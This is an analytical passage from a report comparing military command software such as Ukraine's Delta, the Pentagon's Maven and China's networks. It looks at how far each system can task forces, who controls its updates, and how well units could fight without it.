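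Probasco and colleagues also report that the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to compensate for weaknesses among its officers. Since 2015 Chinese leaders have complained of "five incapables", meaning that some commanders cannot, among other things, judge a situation or make operational decisions. An officer who needs software to judge the situation would find it hard to reject its advice. CW Pakistan (2026) reported in April, citing a paper in a Chinese journal, that military researchers had built an AI agent into a command platform for battalions. The article calls the agent autonomous but also describes it as decision support, so it might not send orders. The platform may also be in very few battalions.

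### Commissars, purges and control of the Chinese network

Units in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) have both a military commander and a political commissar, who represents the party. In *Peace Disease*, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) argue that this could cause disagreement and slow down decisions in combat. They also expect the PLA to have trouble with targets it has not planned for, such as a missile truck on a coast road. Their study for CSIS draws on interviews with people from six countries and territories who have dealt with the PLA directly.

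The same arrangement offers some protection against a coup by officers, because a rebellious commander must win over the commissar too. It would do much less to restrain the party's leaders, since both answer to them. It also protects only against orders that pass through both the commander and the commissar. If headquarters could direct a unit's drones itself, neither would have to agree.

Purges have weakened the human part of the system. Of the 42 military members chosen for the party's Central Committee in 2022, eight had lost their seats or come under investigation by the time of the Pentagon's report, and every theatre command had lost senior leaders to corruption inquiries. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) predicts that a later purge will hinder the theatre commands in large joint operations but cause little disruption in front-line units. A leadership that distrusts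 its officers might also prefer software that needs fewer of them, though there is no direct evidence that this is driving China's plans.

China has concentrated control of the PLA's network information systems in the Information Support Force, which was created in April 2024 and reports directly to the Central Military Commission. The state-owned company CETC has helped build command systems for decades, and newer private companies now sell AI tools to the PLA. It is not publicly known how many of these products share code, or who must approve an update before units install it.

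China has prepared its military network well for jamming and missile attacks. It has laid dedicated fibre-optic cables, which are harder to jam than radio, across the mainland and to its artificial islands in the South China Sea. *China's Evolving Counter Intervention Capabilities* (2024), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, calls the command architecture "redundant and resilient". These strengths would not help a unit whose shared software had been compromised, and could even help the attacker, because orders would keep arriving. How long Chinese units could fight without the network is unknown, and no recent war has tested them.

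### How Ukraine's Delta spread

Delta, Ukraine's combat software, began in 2016 as a digital map that the volunteer group Aerorozvidka made for soldiers in the Donbas. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, which describes the system as it stood in late 2024, says the Defence Ministry took it over in 2023. By August 2024 the whole defence sector had officially adopted it, including the National Guard, the border guards and the National Police. Those three forces work mainly inside the country, so a system that could assign them missions would matter more to someone planning a coup than one limited to the front.

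In August 2025 Ukraine's Defence Minister, Denys Shmyhal, ordered the use of the Delta combat system at every level of command. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels* calls Delta the "unified source for data exchange", and Janes dates his announcement to 6 August. The order does not prove that soldiers use Delta, and CSIS gives only a goal of 100,000 users, not an actual count, so the best evidence of use is the system's traffic.

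| Period | Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | About 106,000 a month | Drone missions planned in Mission Control, a Delta module |
| Two months to early October 2025 | Over 130,000 | Targets hit, as verified in Delta |
| January 2026 | 105,798 | Confirmed drone strikes in a reward programme |
| June 2026 | 200,218 | Confirmed drone strikes in the same programme |
| September 2026 | 1.8 million | Results of completed missions recorded in Mission Control |

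Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian DELTA system has verified over 130,000 Russian targets hit* (2025) gives the 2025 figure. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* gives the strike figures for 2026, and its *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026) gives the September figure.

The first and last rows count different things, one missions planned and the other results recorded, so the 17-fold increase between them over about two years is a poor measure of growth in the use of Mission Control. In early 2026 the ministry also abolished two paper forms and moved that reporting into the module, so part of the increase is paperwork that became digital. The strike figures for January and June are more comparable, and they nearly doubled in five months. However, units earn points for confirmed hits, which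 gives them a reason to record every one. The requirement for video evidence limits false claims but does not remove this incentive.

Other figures also show that Delta carries much of the army's information. In late 2024 soldiers added about 600,000 enemy objects a month to its map, and by June 2026 they were adding more than 8 million new objects, though the exact rate of growth is unclear.

### Does Delta share data or send orders?

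Delta does both, and orders make up a growing share of its use. In late 2024, drone crews mainly used Mission Control to schedule their own flights. A crew entered the time, place and purpose of a mission so that friendly units would not jam its drone or fly through the same area. NATO's researchers would call this de-conflicted command, because the crews avoided interfering with one another but still made their own decisions.

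By August 2025, higher headquarters could use Delta's Mission Control module to assign zones to crews and manage their drones' flight paths, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI war room just got real* (2025). Militarnyi's *DELTA System Scalable to All Levels of Command* describes another module, Target Hub, which lets a user create a target and assign it to whoever is to strike it. Both functions are forms of tasking, and since troops in every corps use Mission Control, tasking through Delta may be widespread, at least among drone units.

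Ukraine's automated tasking reach appears to be much smaller. In the published descriptions, AI finds objects in video and people decide what to do about them. The closest to an exception is a 2024 exercise in Portugal, where Ukraine's navy used Delta to coordinate more than 50 uncrewed vehicles in the air, on land and at sea. CSIS doesn't specify which movements a person approved.

Ukrainian units keep much of their initiative for practical reasons. A drone's crew can see more of its target than a general can, and the crew decides who may watch its video. Each object on the Delta map comes with an image and the name of its source, so a crew that doubts a target can contact the soldier who reported it. This is a better check than most approval buttons because the crew can learn something the software hasn't told it.

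Headquarters can also influence these crews without sending an order. Units earn points that vary by target and can exchange them for equipment. If the ministry raised the value of enemy drone operators, for example, crews across the front would have a reason to hunt for them. Tasking reach would not measure this influence, even though a change in point values could redirect thousands of people in a week. The influence works only on people who want the reward, and it would be a poor way to organise a coup because every crew could see the new values.

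### Control of Delta and fighting without it

A single centre in the Defence Ministry develops and maintains Delta, so Ukraine does not depend on a contractor, but the centre's engineers have a great deal of influence. Delta's software changes often, with more than 30 releases in 2022, the year before the ministry took it over. The centre also runs an app store for soldiers' phones and tablets that lets administrators remotely wipe data from a lost device. Someone who gained control of this function might be able to wipe many phones at once, although use of the store was still voluntary in late 2024.

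A Ukrainian officer told NATO Allied Command Transformation that one login to Delta gives a user access to its different modules. This is convenient, but it also means an intruder with a stolen account could move between them, within that account's permissions. Those permissions differ by level of command, so a private's account should reveal less than a general's.

Delta runs on servers in foreign countries, which protects them from Russian missiles but makes the system dependent on internet access, mostly through Starlink. When Starlink failed in July 2025, crews kept flying without live video. There is no public record of a test in which the links worked but Delta itself was compromised.

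Ukraine has an unplanned backup to Delta in Kropyva, a separate program that first became popular with artillery units and was among the three most-used combat systems in a ministry survey. The two systems share data but were not fully integrated in late 2024, so gunners who know Kropyva could use it if they had to stop trusting Delta.

Kropyva may become a less useful backup as Delta takes on more tasks. In December 2026, Укрінформ's *У системі DELTA запустили модуль для координації військової логістики* (2026) reported a new module, Order Desk, which coordinates supply deliveries to combat positions. A unit that stopped using Delta would lose its map, reporting system, points and perhaps a quick way to ask for ammunition, and Kropyva can replace only some of these.

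### Do allies with the same software share control?

NATO bought its version of Maven in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs the alliance's operations. As AFCEA reported, NATO hosts its own copy and controls the revisions, so an American officer's account on the Pentagon's Maven does not by itself give access to NATO's.

NATO also has few forces of its own. Members lend it ships, aircraft and brigades for particular operations and keep the right to take them back. Its permitted tasking reach therefore depends on what governments have agreed to, and in a crisis may rise from almost nothing to a large force within days. Its technical reach is harder to judge, because an order from NATO's Maven would have to pass into each member's own systems, and it is unknown whether any of them would accept it without a person reading it.

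Britain's digital targeting web is still mainly a plan. In its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, the government promised to spend more than £1 billion on the web and deliver it in 2027. In the review's example, a sensor on a ship or in space finds a threat, and an F-35, a drone or a cyber operation disables it. The British Army tested a smaller reconnaissance and strike system, Asgard, in Estonia in May 2025. These announcements describe the path from sensor to shooter but not who would send the order. Britain also signed a partnership with Palantir in September 2025 that covers military planning and targeting, but this does not establish that Palantir will supply the web's central software.

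Germany may soon offer a clearer case of shared software under separate control. On 24 November 2026 Ukraine announced that the German defence minister had signed a letter of intent to use Delta and help develop it. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA* (2026) says that Germany will be able to adapt the system to its own needs, but will not get access to Ukraine's operational data by using or developing it. The two governments still have to sign an agreement on the technical and legal terms, which will affect how much direct control Ukrainian engineers have over German forces. They will have little if Germany runs its own servers and reviews the code before installing it, and more if it accepts automatic updates from Kyiv.

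Running separate copies of the same software divides authority much more effectively than it limits shared technical risk. Suppose five allies with 200 shooters each buy the same company's software. If each runs its own copy and gives its own orders, no system can task more than 20% of the combined force. But all 1,000 shooters depend on one supplier, and a hidden flaw in the original code could reach every copy. If the allies test updates independently, without all relying on the supplier's own tests, they have five chances to find the flaw.

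Links between different products spread risk differently. In 2023 Delta exchanged data with 15 command systems from ten countries, and in 2024 engineers connected it to Topaz, the Polish software that directs the fire of Krab howitzers. Such links let countries share a picture of the battlefield while keeping their own suppliers. A false target in Delta might reach Topaz, but a faulty Delta update would not change Topaz's code.

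### Which indicators can be compared?

The evidence supports only a rough comparison. In the table, "unknown" means that there is no reliable public figure or description.

| Force | How much is connected | Data or orders | Who controls the software | Without the shared system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Every combatant command uses Maven; share of shooters unknown | Both, but who receives Maven's orders is unclear | The Pentagon, with heavy dependence on Palantir and Anduril | Army units have practised without links; loss of the shared software largely untested |
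| China | Joint centres in every theatre; share of units on the common platform unknown | Central command is the aim; share of orders sent by software unknown | A central military force oversees the networks; update approvals unknown | Strong cables and backups; endurance unknown |
| Ukraine | Required at all levels; number of users unknown | Both, with crews carrying out the orders | One centre in the Defence Ministry | Units have coped with short outages; Kropyva covers some functions |
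| NATO | Allied Command Operations has its own Maven; links to members' shooters unknown | Data and planning; route for orders unknown | NATO controls its copy, Palantir the original code | Members keep national systems; results of any test unknown |
| Britain | Planned for 2027 | Intended to connect sensors and shooters; route for orders unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Automated tasking reach is unknown for all five armed forces. It would be the most useful figure for comparing them, because it means the same thing whatever a country calls its programmes. The number of independent layers, the approvals needed for an update and the share of shooters that can fight alone can also be compared across countries. An analyst would need to define "shooter" the same way each time, since Ukraine's force has far more small drones than the others.

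Several American indicators work poorly for other armed forces. "Programme of record" and "authority to operate" are terms from American budgeting and approval rules. Neither would have revealed Delta's early spread, because volunteers built it and soldiers used it for years before the ministry made it compulsory. China does not publish a budget line for its command network. Its purchasing requests are a partial substitute, but they leave out classified work, and counting them gives small experiments the same weight as large projects.

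Counts of Link 16 terminals are also misleading outside the forces that rely on them. Ukrainian soldiers open Delta on ordinary phones and tablets, so a terminal count would make one of the world's most connected armies look almost disconnected. User counts can overstate integration because they don't show how close users are to the weapons. Most of the hundred thousand Maven accounts belong to headquarters staff, while many Delta users are in trenches or flying drones.

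Strike counts are the most misleading of these indicators to compare between armed forces. Ukraine recorded more than 6,600 drone strikes a day in June 2026, nearly 20 times the average rate in the American campaign against Iran. But many of the Ukrainian strikes hit a single soldier, vehicle or small drone, while an American strike may use several large bombs on one building. The Ukrainian total also came from thousands of crews, each of which could have refused to fly.
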